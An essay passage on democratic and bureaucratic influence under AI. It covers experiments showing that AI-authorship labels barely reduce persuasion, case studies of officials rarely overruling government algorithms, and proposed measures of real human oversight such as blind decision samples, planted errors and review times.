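Voters can keep the right to vote and still lose influence if AI supplies most of the arguments they hear. A common proposal is to label AI-written political messages so that people can discount them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024 and found that the labels did not make the messages less persuasive (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*).

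Each participant rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again. Few people had firm views on these policies, which included letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

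Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, which is the more useful comparison because human-written messages would normally carry none. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the effect by up to about 1.7 points, or nearly a fifth. Participants did not ignore the labels, since 94.6 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

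Older people did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues warn that a label might matter more for personal stories than for the messages they tested, which relied on evidence and logic that readers can assess without knowing the author. It might also matter more on subjects where people already distrust the other side. Because AI wrote every message, the experiment can't show whether people would have written better ones.

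Parties that compete for votes have no reason to give up such messages, and a label that loses them little support will not make them do so. Rules about who counts as a participant look more promising than labels. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on an American internet regulation were fake, including 7.7 million that one student had generated with software. An agency that accepted comments only from people whose identity it had verified could still receive machine-written arguments, but it would know how many people had submitted them.

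### Whether officials change automated decisions

Most of these rules assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. Ben Green questioned this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, and that promising oversight helps governments adopt faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm.

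From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group. Some clerks lacked the time to consider the result, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

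Newer studies have more mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system, which may have made them unusually wary. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Cheng et al. (2022) estimated that the score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and that the workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

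Human oversight of algorithms does not always improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 per cent did better. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed a discriminatory AI's advice as often as a fair one's.

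Sele and Chugunova (2024) found some support for Green's worry about false reassurance. In their experiment, 292 people chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another person. They chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its predictions, but they were less likely to adjust the least accurate ones.

People can therefore keep real influence over automated decisions, particularly if they have time and know things that aren't in the tool's data, as the child-welfare workers did. But most of these tools produced only a score or a short recommendation, while current AI systems can draft the whole decision, with reasons. Officials need only a reason to depart from a score, but they may have to write a new decision if they disagree with a ten-page draft. They will probably overrule drafts less often than these studies suggest.

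### Measuring who decides

The reversal rate, the share of recommendations that officials change, is a weak measure of their influence on its own. Suppose software handles 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. Officials change 100 results, correcting 60 mistakes and making 40 correct results wrong. The reversal rate is 1 per cent, which might suggest either excellent software or inattentive officials. But the officials caught only 12 per cent of the mistakes and reduced the total from 500 to 480.

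An agency could learn more by having officials decide a random sample of cases before they see the machine's answer. If they disagree with the machine in 15 per cent of those cases but change only 1 per cent of its recommendations in ordinary work, they are accepting its answer in most of the cases they would have decided differently. The agency could also plant known mistakes among the drafts, count how many officials catch, and withdraw the rest before they affect anyone. Airports already test luggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

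Measuring how long reviewers spend on each case can reveal the worst failures of human review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they rejected with the help of software. Cigna disputed the report, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A longer time is weaker evidence, since an official can leave a file open without reading it.

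Human oversight also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree with a recommendation. Privacy International, a British campaign group, obtained documents about a Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases. Officials had to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections would remove this bias toward accepting, and make it riskier for officials to approve recommendations without reading them.

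None of these measures covers the influence people have by setting the rules. Officials in a tax office may never overrule their software, but parliament can change the tax rates and the software will apply the new ones. For such systems, more useful measures are how long a change ordered by elected politicians takes to show up in decisions, and whether the agency can make the change without the company that built the system.
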